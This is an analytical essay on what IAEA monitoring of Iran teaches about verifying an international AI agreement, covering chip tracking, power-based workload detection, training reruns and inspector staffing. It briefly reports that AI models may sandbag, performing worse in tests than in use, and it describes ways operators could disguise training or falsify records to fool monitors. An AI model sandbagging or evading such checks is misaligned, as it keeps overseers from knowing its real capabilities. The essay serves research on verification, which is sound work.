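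New cameras in the workshops would record every centrifuge made from then on. To estimate how many Iran made earlier, inspectors would have to compare production records with purchases of raw materials, interview staff, and count and tag the remaining parts and the machines that make them. Schiff doubts that such an estimate could ever be complete. The strikes probably destroyed some of the records, and attackers have killed several leading scientists, so even a fully cooperative government might be unable to give a full account. The agency has described these gaps as "not possible to restore".

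The two gaps also make each other more dangerous. Missing uranium would be much less worrying if the agency knew that Iran had no spare centrifuges. Schiff writes that a plant with enough advanced machines could, in theory, enrich the remaining 60 percent stock to weapons grade in under a month, although a plant improvised in wartime would probably take longer.

The table shows how far the agency could recover in each case.

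| Interruption | Did the cameras record? | What could restore the record |
|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhya, two weeks in 2022 | Yes | Downloading the images |
| Iran, February 2021 to June 2022 | Yes, except at Karaj | Iran's release of the recordings, and checks that they are complete |
| Karaj, June to December 2021 | No | Nothing fully; records, interviews and counts could give an estimate |
| Iran's centrifuge workshops since June 2022 | No | The same, with far more uncertainty |
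| Iran's bombed sites since June 2025 | Apparently not | Access, recovery and new measurements |

On-site storage preserves the record when a link breaks, but it cannot cover a period when no camera was running. The agency then has to establish a new baseline, an agreed account of what exists now, which requires inspectors on site and a state that lets them in. After the cameras were removed in 2022, Grossi said that "no one can go into an agreement without knowing what your baseline is", according to the International Crisis Group.

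### Is removing a camera a useful alarm?

One could argue that the monitoring in Iran worked. A state that wants to use a monitored workshop for a secret program has to hide the work from the cameras or remove them. If it removes them, the agency finds out almost at once. In June 2022 Iran announced the removal by letter, and Grossi informed the board while the removal was still under way. This turned a secret violation into an open dispute and gave other governments a chance to act before Iran had a weapon.

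Such an alarm is stronger evidence of a secret program when honest states would rarely set it off. Suppose analysts put the chance of a secret program at 5 percent, and a state with such a program would remove the cameras 90 percent of the time. Removal would raise the chance of a secret program to only about 14 percent if an honest state in a political quarrel would also remove them 30 percent of the time, but to about 61 percent if an honest state would do so just 3 percent of the time.

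Iran's case was closer to the first kind. Its government said the equipment went beyond Iran's safeguards obligations, and the United States had already withdrawn from the deal under which the agency installed it. Removing the cameras could have been preparation for cheating, a bargaining move or both.

An alarm also has to leave enough time for a response:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the state needs to finish

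The IAEA noticed the removal within a day, but its board didn't find a breach until three years later, and then mainly because of old undeclared sites. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the board then put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council in June, September and November 2025 and again in March 2026, to give Iran time to change course. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) report in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* that the board voted to do so on 9 September 2026, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. The vote came 15 months after the finding. The board normally meets once a quarter, so even a prompt decision could come too late if enriching the remaining uranium took less than a month.

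Israel and the United States responded with attacks outside any agreed procedure. The attacks made the uranium much harder to account for and gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to keep inspectors out. In The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran objects that nobody can guarantee the United States would not use inspection results for further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents the agency from returning and that Iran is stonewalling.

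The alarm was therefore useful, but governments learned from it only that they had lost information, not what Iran did next. An agreement could make the same cameras more useful by setting in advance how long a gap may last, what the state must then declare, how soon inspectors may enter and what happens if the state refuses. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* calls for deadlines for Iran's answers to the agency. Schiff would tie the first financial relief to specific steps, such as access to the bombed sites and a physical check of the uranium.

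Such terms would also make the alarm easier to interpret, because a state with nothing to hide would have more reason to leave the cameras in place. The deadlines would have to be short. For Iran's centrifuge workshops, the agency thought it could tolerate a gap of three to four weeks, which is shorter than the usual time between its board meetings.

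## What would an AI agreement ask a verifier to check, and how far does the nuclear comparison hold?

In Iran, the IAEA could judge how long a gap in monitoring was tolerable because it knew roughly how many centrifuges a workshop could build and how many a bomb program would need. The verifier of an AI agreement would need comparable figures for computing, and governments have not agreed on any. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no international agreement that limits AI and provides for checks on compliance.

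The United States and China are still at the stage of talks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not limits or inspections. In Shenzhen that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this would work.

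Researchers have gone further than governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the United States and China could turn shared safety goals into claims each could check. It concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

### Three kinds of rule

Developers train an AI model on specialized chips, which process a huge amount of data and gradually adjust billions of numbers called the model's weights. They then run the finished model to answer questions or do other work. An agreement could limit training, require safety tests, or restrict how companies and governments use the model.

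A limit on training would probably take the form of a maximum number of calculations:

calculations in a training run = chips × calculations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days, do about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. To enforce a limit on computation, the verifier has to know how many chips there are, where they are and what they have been used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the chips' locations. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved. With future chips, the verifier might instead estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world.

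The data center's operator would then show that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden run. Suppose the run would take 10,000 chips 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. A data center with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours over the same 90 days. If the verifier can confirm what 85 percent of them were for, 16.2 million are left unexplained, which is too few for the run. But two such data centers would have 32.4 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that even fairly small data centers might need monitoring.

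Under the second kind of rule, a developer might have to test whether a new model would help people make weapons of mass destruction, and fix any serious problem before releasing it widely. The verifier needs to know that the developer tested the same model it released. Comparing hashes of the weights can show this, much as a hash shows the IAEA that nobody has altered a camera's picture. Both sides also need to run the test without exposing the weights or the questions. One way is confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data encrypted and runs only code that both sides have approved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic.

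Even a secure test of the right model is of little use if it doesn't show what the model can do. A model may perform worse in a test than in use, a problem that doesn't arise when an inspector weighs plutonium. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this behavior, known as sandbagging, among the open problems of testing. Baker and colleagues treat the design of good tests as a separate problem from verification, which is reasonable, but an agreement would need both.

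Restrictions on use are harder to check, because the verifier has to know about every running copy of a model. A rule might allow only approved models to run on a large scale and require filters that block dangerous requests. The evidence would include which model is running on each group of chips and records of its inputs and outputs. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by a developer of verification tools, gives a typical claim to check: that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed certain tests. Testing the company's public products would not be enough because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the important use may not be public, and a dishonest developer might recognize the verifier's questions and arrange for acceptable answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and monitoring it closely.

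### Proposals that borrow from nuclear verification

Baker worked out in 2023 how a verifier could keep accounts of advanced chips with methods adapted from nuclear arms control. States would declare each chip's location and serial number. Inspectors would pick numbers at random, ask to see those chips, and check that nobody had removed or altered them. Random selection keeps the work manageable:

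chips to examine = log(1 − desired chance of detection) / log(1 − share of chips removed or altered)

If a state has a million chips and would have to divert 10,000 of them to break the agreement, inspectors need to check only about 230 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

Baker also roughly estimated the cost. There were then between 100 and 1,000 large data centers in the world, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year. Interruptions to data centers would cost perhaps 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear plants. Baker warned against treating these figures as robust, and companies have built many more data centers since.

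Sampling a list can't reveal chips that were never on it. To find those, Baker would monitor the factories that make advanced chips and the companies that supply their machines, and would let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice.

Counting chips doesn't show what the chips compute. Two years later, Baker and colleagues adapted a framework used by the IAEA into four things that a verifier of AI rules has to establish. The table pairs each with its nearest counterpart in safeguards. These pairings are an interpretation and not part of their study.

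| What the verifier has to establish | Nearest counterpart in safeguards |
|---|---|
| Declared training and use happened as described | Comparing a plant's books with its material |
| The declared models, data and code obey the rules | Checking that uranium is enriched no further than allowed |
| Declared data centers did no undeclared work | Looking for misuse of a declared plant |
| There are no undeclared data centers | Looking for secret plants |

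A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of the four was easiest to get around. The study therefore describes six separate "layers", each meant to cover all four. The layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government whose staff were loyal.

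Harack and colleagues estimated which agreements states could verify at the time of writing and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
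| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centers depends on a neutral data center that does not exist yet, which the parties would build and guard together. Each ordinary data center would produce a hash of every piece of work it did. Later, the operator would send the underlying data to the neutral center, where software would confirm that it matched the hash and check it against the rules, and only the verdict would leave the center. The hashes could come from confidential computing or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think the network devices might take only months to develop and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years. Chip features are also hard to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

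Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology. They say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but that physical access can often take their place. Until remote methods mature, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching chips off, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agreement signed soon would therefore need many inspectors at first, as nuclear safeguards did.

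### What chips have in common with nuclear material

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical objects that are hard to make. Their production should be even easier to monitor, because a handful of companies make nearly all of them, while uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread over many countries. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips, a large building and a lot of electricity, and a suspiciously large electricity supply gave away Iraq's factory at Tarmiya. Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than search for hidden data centers, since a state could divide its chips among many ordinary-looking buildings.

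In an AI agreement, as in nuclear safeguards, declarations can give inspectors specific claims to test, such as a state's list of its data centers. Some countries already require AI developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that such reporting does not replace external checks.

The owners of both kinds of facility worry about spies, but states still accepted IAEA cameras near secret centrifuge designs. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a later treaty let inspectors count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the warheads' design. Baker takes this as evidence that governments will tolerate inspectors near their secrets if the inspection method hides enough.

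Data centers may need better protection for their secrets during inspections than missiles did. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector who sees a centrifuge hall still cannot build one. According to Harack and colleagues, fear of exposing trade secrets is one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of checks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention, and how the world learned of it from defectors.

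### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because a plant that ships 8 kg of plutonium has 8 kg less in stock. A model's owner can send a copy abroad and still have the original, so no inventory can prove that nobody else has the model. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show convincingly that data has not been copied. A verifier can keep accounts of chips, but a limit on training does not stop people from using a finished model that has already leaked.

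Chips, like nuclear plants, can do both permitted and forbidden work. But forbidden nuclear work leaves physical evidence. Weapons-grade uranium differs physically from reactor fuel, and processing it leaves traces that the IAEA can find in dust samples. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. Baker finds no obvious counterpart to dust samples for chips, so the verifier has to observe the work as it happens or rely on records of it.

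A camera in a data center can show that nobody has removed a chip, but not what the chip is computing. Power use gives some indication, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably identify the work if a state were trying to disguise it. They suggest restricting what the chips can do instead. Chips must exchange enormous amounts of data to train a large model, but very little to answer questions in text. An agreement could allow, say, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a model but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would then have to check the cables, which they can see in person or on camera.

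AI also has no settled counterpart to the significant quantity. Baker and colleagues use "thousands" of high-end chips running for several months, which they admit is imprecise. They avoid defining the threshold by today's best chips, since these may be ordinary consumer products in a few years. The amount of computing is also only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained on the right data may be enough for some military purposes.

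Any limit that governments did agree on would go out of date. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as in 1970, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the requirement halved every year, a forbidden run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in three years. Inspectors checking a stock of a million chips would then have to examine about 1,840 of them instead of 230 for the same chance of detecting a diversion. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would then apply to more and more ordinary companies. Baker and colleagues conclude that such rules probably can't hold back a given ability forever. But they can give governments time to understand it and prepare defenses before it spreads.

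More and faster chips have a similar effect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development during which the supply of computing keeps growing. That growth lets a state that secretly resumes work catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves other governments less time to respond. Iran's growing stock of centrifuges also shortened the time to respond, but the IAEA could assume that a software update would not make each centrifuge several times more productive.

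### Does the comparison help or mislead?

Two papers argue that verifying AI differs fundamentally from verifying nuclear material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harm in advance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI capabilities "have no equivalent". Unless it solved this problem, an "IAEA for AI" would lack the measurements that make the IAEA's findings credible.

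This objection is strong against rules about what a model can do, but much weaker against rules about chips, which inspectors can count, and limits on computing, which power meters and network traffic can help to check. However, governments care about chips mainly because of what models trained on them can do. As algorithms improve, developers could train dangerous models while staying within a computing limit, even if a verifier confirmed that they complied with it.

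*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and defends it. Critics have objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on similarity. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Baker and colleagues' four-part framework illustrates what the comparison can offer, since it keeps the logic of the IAEA's approach but changes nearly all the tools.

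Baker bases his "qualified optimism" on how nuclear safeguards grew. They first covered only research and experimental reactors. States later extended them to all declared facilities in many countries, and then to finding undeclared ones after Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered. Short-notice inspections, which governments would once have rejected as a violation of sovereignty, became routine. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments can easily strengthen later. But nuclear safeguards had decades to develop while the danger of a kilogram of plutonium stayed the same, and governments may not have that much time with AI.

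The IAEA is also a less obvious model for political reasons. It mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and it inspects very few facilities in the recognized nuclear-weapon states. An AI agreement between the United States and China would put both countries' most valuable AI facilities under inspection, including some that their armed forces and intelligence services use. The IAEA's experience with automation comes mostly from civilian plants, whose owners had fewer secrets to protect. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Under START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, each side kept inspectors around the clock at certain sites of the other, and they could search any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

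### Records that software can read and hosts can falsify

Software can inspect a data center more easily than a pond hall in some ways, because a data center's work is already digital. Software can compare a record of that work directly with a declaration, whereas the IAEA needed thousands of labeled pictures to teach software to recognize a cask. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping network cables to record the traffic between chips, then checking a random sample of the records on computers cut off from any network. The evidence could show when a model ran and which chips ran it each time.

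Software can also repeat part of a training run, which has no parallel in nuclear inspection because inspectors cannot rerun a past fuel transfer. A trusted computer can take the model as it stood at one point in training, apply the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the declared one. If an operator had falsified 5 percent of the records, checking 45 at random would give a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. Results may differ slightly even when the records are accurate, for example because chips add numbers in a different order, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

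But the host owns the machines that produce the records. A hash, like the signature on a camera's picture, does not prove that the record was true when the machine made it. An operator could send the real traffic through an unmonitored cable, or leave some of the work out of the declaration. An operator could also try to design code and data that pass a rerun while hiding what the chips really did, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem. Faking a digital record may take only software, without the crane and shielded cask required to fake a transfer of spent fuel.

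As in a nuclear plant, a second kind of instrument can help expose false records. In a data center, it would measure physical quantities such as electricity use, which the operator cannot change by editing a file. If the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of the electricity the chips used, the verifier has a reason to ask about the rest. Measurement error limits this check, as it does in a plutonium plant. With an uncertainty of 10 percent, an operator with 50,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000.

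## Which checks in an AI agreement could be automated, and which would need people?

Judging by the first experiments, measuring a data center's hidden work to within 10 percent would be a good result. Researchers ran most of these experiments in 2026, usually on a single chip, on small models or in simulation. The table compares eight checks with the IAEA tasks they most resemble. The column on IAEA automation describes what the agency has done, and the last column is inference.

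| Check | Closest IAEA task | How far the IAEA has automated it | AI method in late 2026 | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Taking inventory | Partly: networked devices report their identity, and a robot helps check spent fuel | Prototypes that estimate location from reply times | Count random samples and look for chips that don't reply |
| Reviewing cameras and seals | Surveillance review | Software flags images at a few plants | Apparently untested in data centers | Follow up unexplained removals |
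| Classifying workloads | Monitoring enrichment or reactor power | Largely, with fixed calculations | 97–98% accuracy in tests, less against some disguises | Install and protect sensors, investigate alarms |
| Re-running samples of training | Measuring a random sample of items | Little | Works on very small models | Guard the trusted computers, judge mismatches |
| Searching for undeclared data centers | Looking for secret plants | Software sorts documents and compares images | Similar tools, accuracy unknown | Visit suspicious sites |
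| Examining code and safety records | Checking accounts and designs | Partly: arithmetic and data entry | Language models that read code, but no reliable test for deceptive code | Decide whether the evidence satisfies the rule |
| Interviewing staff | Questioning plant operators | Not at all | Transcription, translation, comparison of answers | Hold the interviews and protect witnesses |
| Declaring a violation | A finding by the Board of Governors | Not at all | Automatic notice of missed deadlines | Decide and take responsibility |

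### Chips, cameras and seals

AI chips could report their identities remotely, as the IAEA's networked cameras do. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

largest possible distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of that server. That is enough to tell whether the chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building it is in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how the United States could run such checks on exported chips. Manufacturers would send out a firmware update, trusted servers would be located near the main data center hubs, and the export-control office would periodically ask companies to run the check.

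Technology for verifying the location of AI chips is fairly close to use. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has built location software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a US House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirement potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing.

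The bill would also accept inspections instead of electronic checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knew the date of an audit could move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at random or at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion.

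A reply proves only that something holding the secret key is near the server. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could answer from another machine. A chip will also fail to reply if it is broken, switched off or packed in a crate. If 1 percent of a million chips failed to reply one month, the verifier would have 10,000 absences to explain, most of which would probably have innocent causes. Software could sort them by likely cause, but inspectors would have to look for a sample of the missing chips.

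There seems to be no published trial of automated camera review in a data center for this purpose. The task looks easier than following a cask through a pond hall, because racks of chips should stay where they are. Simple motion detection might therefore be enough for much of the building. Repairs are the main complication. A data center that replaces 4 percent of its 50,000 chips each year would remove about 2,000, or more than five a day. Software could match each removal with the repair log and the chip's serial number. Inspectors would then check that the removed chips had gone back to the manufacturer or been destroyed. Electronic seals on the server cases could log each opening, but Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to develop.

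### Telling training from other work

The AI counterpart of the IAEA's enrichment monitor would be an instrument that shows whether chips are training a model or only running a finished one. Training is recognizable because it includes a pause to update the model's weights, during which the chip draws less power.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier that identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to detect them. Accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises when the classifier had not seen them before. The operator also controls the machine that produces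 the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents the operator from falsifying them.

An external probe avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier separated training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing each on a classifier that had been trained on only the other three. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which trained only a small part of the model and mixed the training with ordinary use, 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent.

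The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. However, the researchers expect that a probe like theirs would need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Although the analysis is automatic, the sensor may need more guarding than an IAEA camera does.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the chip's current during permitted work and later flags anything that looks different. On one chip running one small model, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

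One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held, a data center that monitored 50,000 chips separately would get about 5,700 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to combine signals from many chips, which Kimpson did not test.

The method can also fail unnoticed. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms on honest work. The verifier therefore has to watch the reference recordings being made and later test the monitor with hidden training of its own. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

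A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install and guard. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this signal and wrote a program that follows the rhythm as it drifts. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of the periods without a training run.

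An operator could blur the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do between exchanges. The most effective version hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught 87 percent of these runs, and the operator needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. These results come from a model of a data center, not a real one. Some legitimate work has a similar rhythm and would also set off the alarm.

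Watching for longer also keeps the number of false alarms manageable. If each five-minute period had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 200 data centers would produce 576 false alarms a day. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day, which would mean about one false alarm every five days across the same 200 data centers.

Power measurements are much worse at showing how *much* computing took place. The energy needed for one calculation depends on the chip's settings, the format of the numbers and even their values. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else:

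hidden calculations = (energy the declared work could plausibly have used − energy it really used) / energy per hidden calculation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when, among other conditions, the verifier could re-run the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, and the hidden work was of a kind that takes more energy. No method for observing the clock speed from outside is ready for use, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole data center.

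### Repeating part of a training run

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a check that repeats parts of a training run, using models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, far smaller than a leading model. The developer saves the state of the model at regular points and posts a hash of these records. After the hash is posted, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. A developer who could predict the draw would do the chosen segments honestly and fake the rest. If a tenth of the segments are fake, repeating 22 segments gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

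SciCheck also looked for suspicious patterns in the statistics of the whole run, but this check could not distinguish honest runs from faked ones that copied real statistics. The two checks together rejected at most 4.4 percent of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model once, mainly because the verifier trained a comparison model for the statistical check. That is too much to be practical for a leading model. Repeating a few segments took little computing, so that part might work on a large scale.

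Even an honest segment may not repeat exactly, because the order of additions can depend on how busy the server is (*DiFR*, 2025) or because the verifier uses different hardware (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026). If the verifier accepts small differences, a dishonest operator can exploit them, for instance to hide a message in a model's answers.

For finished models, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely removed this problem. If the operator records the right details, software can reproduce a language model's output exactly, even when the original ran on a different type of Nvidia chip. The rounding errors then help show which hardware and software produced the output. For training, verifiers still have to allow for some variation. *OVIG* (2026), another method based on partial repetition, sets the allowance by experiment.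 According to the paper, cryptographic proofs could make repetition unnecessary but still take a lot of computation for large models.

Once the system is set up, rerunning segments should need very little labor. Most of the human work would go into building and guarding the neutral data center, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Searches, documents and interviews

Meters and repeated calculations work only at sites the verifier knows about. Finding other sites resembles the IAEA's evaluation of a whole country, where nobody can measure how much the search misses.

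Remote detection works much better for nuclear explosions than for hidden data centers. Baker describes a network of 300 stations that pick up the waves and airborne particles from a nuclear test. A hidden data center gives off heat, but so do factories and ordinary data centers. A state might also put its chips somewhere unusual, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal them there, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough for a leading model. AI agents could search building permits, electricity contracts and customs records in every relevant language, but inspectors would still have to visit the most suspicious sites.

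AI could already do more to check code and safety records than the IAEA's software does to check nuclear accounts. A language model could read a developer's training code overnight and compare it with what the developer declared, though deceptive code could still fool it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate a rival's model and reveal only the result, so that no foreign inspector would see the model. People would still have to decide what the rules mean, such as whether a safety test counts if the developer tested the model without internet access and then released it with access.

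Interviews need little new technology, but AI could make them more productive. Software could transcribe fifty interviews, translate them and find contradictions in them within an hour. Baker and colleagues also mention better lie detection, but warn that governments could abuse it. An engineer who risks prison by talking will want to know who is listening and who offers protection, and only an institution with some power can answer convincingly.

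### Who declares a violation

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no independent body like the IAEA to report violations. Wasil and colleagues describe how joint commissions handled disputes by consensus, which let an accused state block a finding against itself. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the New START treaty, partly for refusing to reschedule inspections. Russia suspended its participation the next month.

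An AI agreement could automate part of this step by defining some events as violations in advance. If a power meter stays offline for more than 72 hours, for instance, software could notify all parties without anyone having to make an accusation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. They advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, particularly if the equipment that monitors chips can also switch them off.

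### A staffing example

Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centers. All the figures here are invented:

- Without automation, each data center takes 200 working days a year, including travel.
- Resolving discrepancies and writing conclusions takes 30 of those days. Data review and site visits take the rest.
- Software makes data review ten times as fast and leaves the other work unchanged.
- Servicing sensors, testing software and investigating false alarms add 10 days per data center, or 5 percent of the original total.
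- Each employee works 220 days a year.

Without automation, the verifier needs 40,000 working days, or about 182 employees. The savings formula used earlier for the IAEA (unautomated share + automated share / speedup + new work) gives the following results.

| | Mostly data review | Mostly site visits |
|---|---|---|
| Data review per data center | 120 days | 50 days |
| Site visits per data center | 50 days | 120 days |
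| Discrepancies and conclusions | 30 days | 30 days |
| Share of work automated | 60% | 25% |
| Work remaining | 40% + 6% + 5% = 51% | 75% + 2.5% + 5% = 82.5% |
| Employees needed | 93 | 150 |

The 50 days of visits could be five five-day trips a year by two people, and the 120 days could be six five-day trips by four people. The same software reduces the staff needed by 89 in the first case and 32 in the second. If it were 50 times as fast instead of ten times, total staff would fall only to 84 and 146. But if remote checks made half the visits unnecessary, the verifier that relies mostly on visits would need about 95 employees instead of 150.

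The allowance for new work may be too small. One false alarm every five days is 73 a year. If each took ten working days to investigate, including a visit, they would use 730 days, more than a third of the 2,000 days set aside.

Permanent guards would change the result far more. Keeping one inspector at a site around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year. Covering 200 data centers would take 219,000 shifts and about 995 employees, more than three times the number of inspectors at the IAEA. If sensors need constant guarding, faster analysis would hardly reduce the number of staff, and the most useful invention would be a sensor that both sides trusted unguarded.

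An agreement signed soon would probably resemble the case with many visits. Data review could become a larger share of the work as sensors improved, but the IAEA's history can't show how an AI verifier's staff would divide their time.

### Would more capable AI change the answer?

Automation may now be easier than the IAEA's experience suggests. The agency has deployed neural networks that recognize casks. AI agents of late 2026 can also read code, search archives, write software and carry out long investigations by themselves. They need few labeled pictures, a shortage of which slowed the development of the IAEA's tools.

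This objection is correct about recognition and reasoning. Agents could do much of the work of resolving discrepancies, such as tracing a mismatch through repair logs and drafting questions for the operator. If they also made that work ten times as fast in the staffing example, the verifier would need 68 employees instead of 93 in the case with mostly data review, and 125 instead of 150 in the case with mostly visits. AI also speeds up the development of verification methods. For example, Kimpson and colleagues used language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, to write and debug the software for their study of hidden computing.

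Better reasoning cannot supply information that nobody measured. In the same study, the researchers found that two schedules could use the same amount of energy even though one included hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of the chip's capacity. Even a perfect analyst who had only the energy total could not tell the schedules apart. The verifier would need another kind of measurement, and somebody would have to install, protect and check the sensor that takes it.

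A more capable model would not have made Iran put the IAEA's cameras back or recovered the missing recording from Karaj. Governments would also have to grant it the right to enter a building or declare a state in violation. The IAEA's record is good evidence that a lack of access, trustworthy data or legal authority can limit a verifier however well its software works. It is an inference that the same gaps would limit verification of an AI agreement to the same degree.

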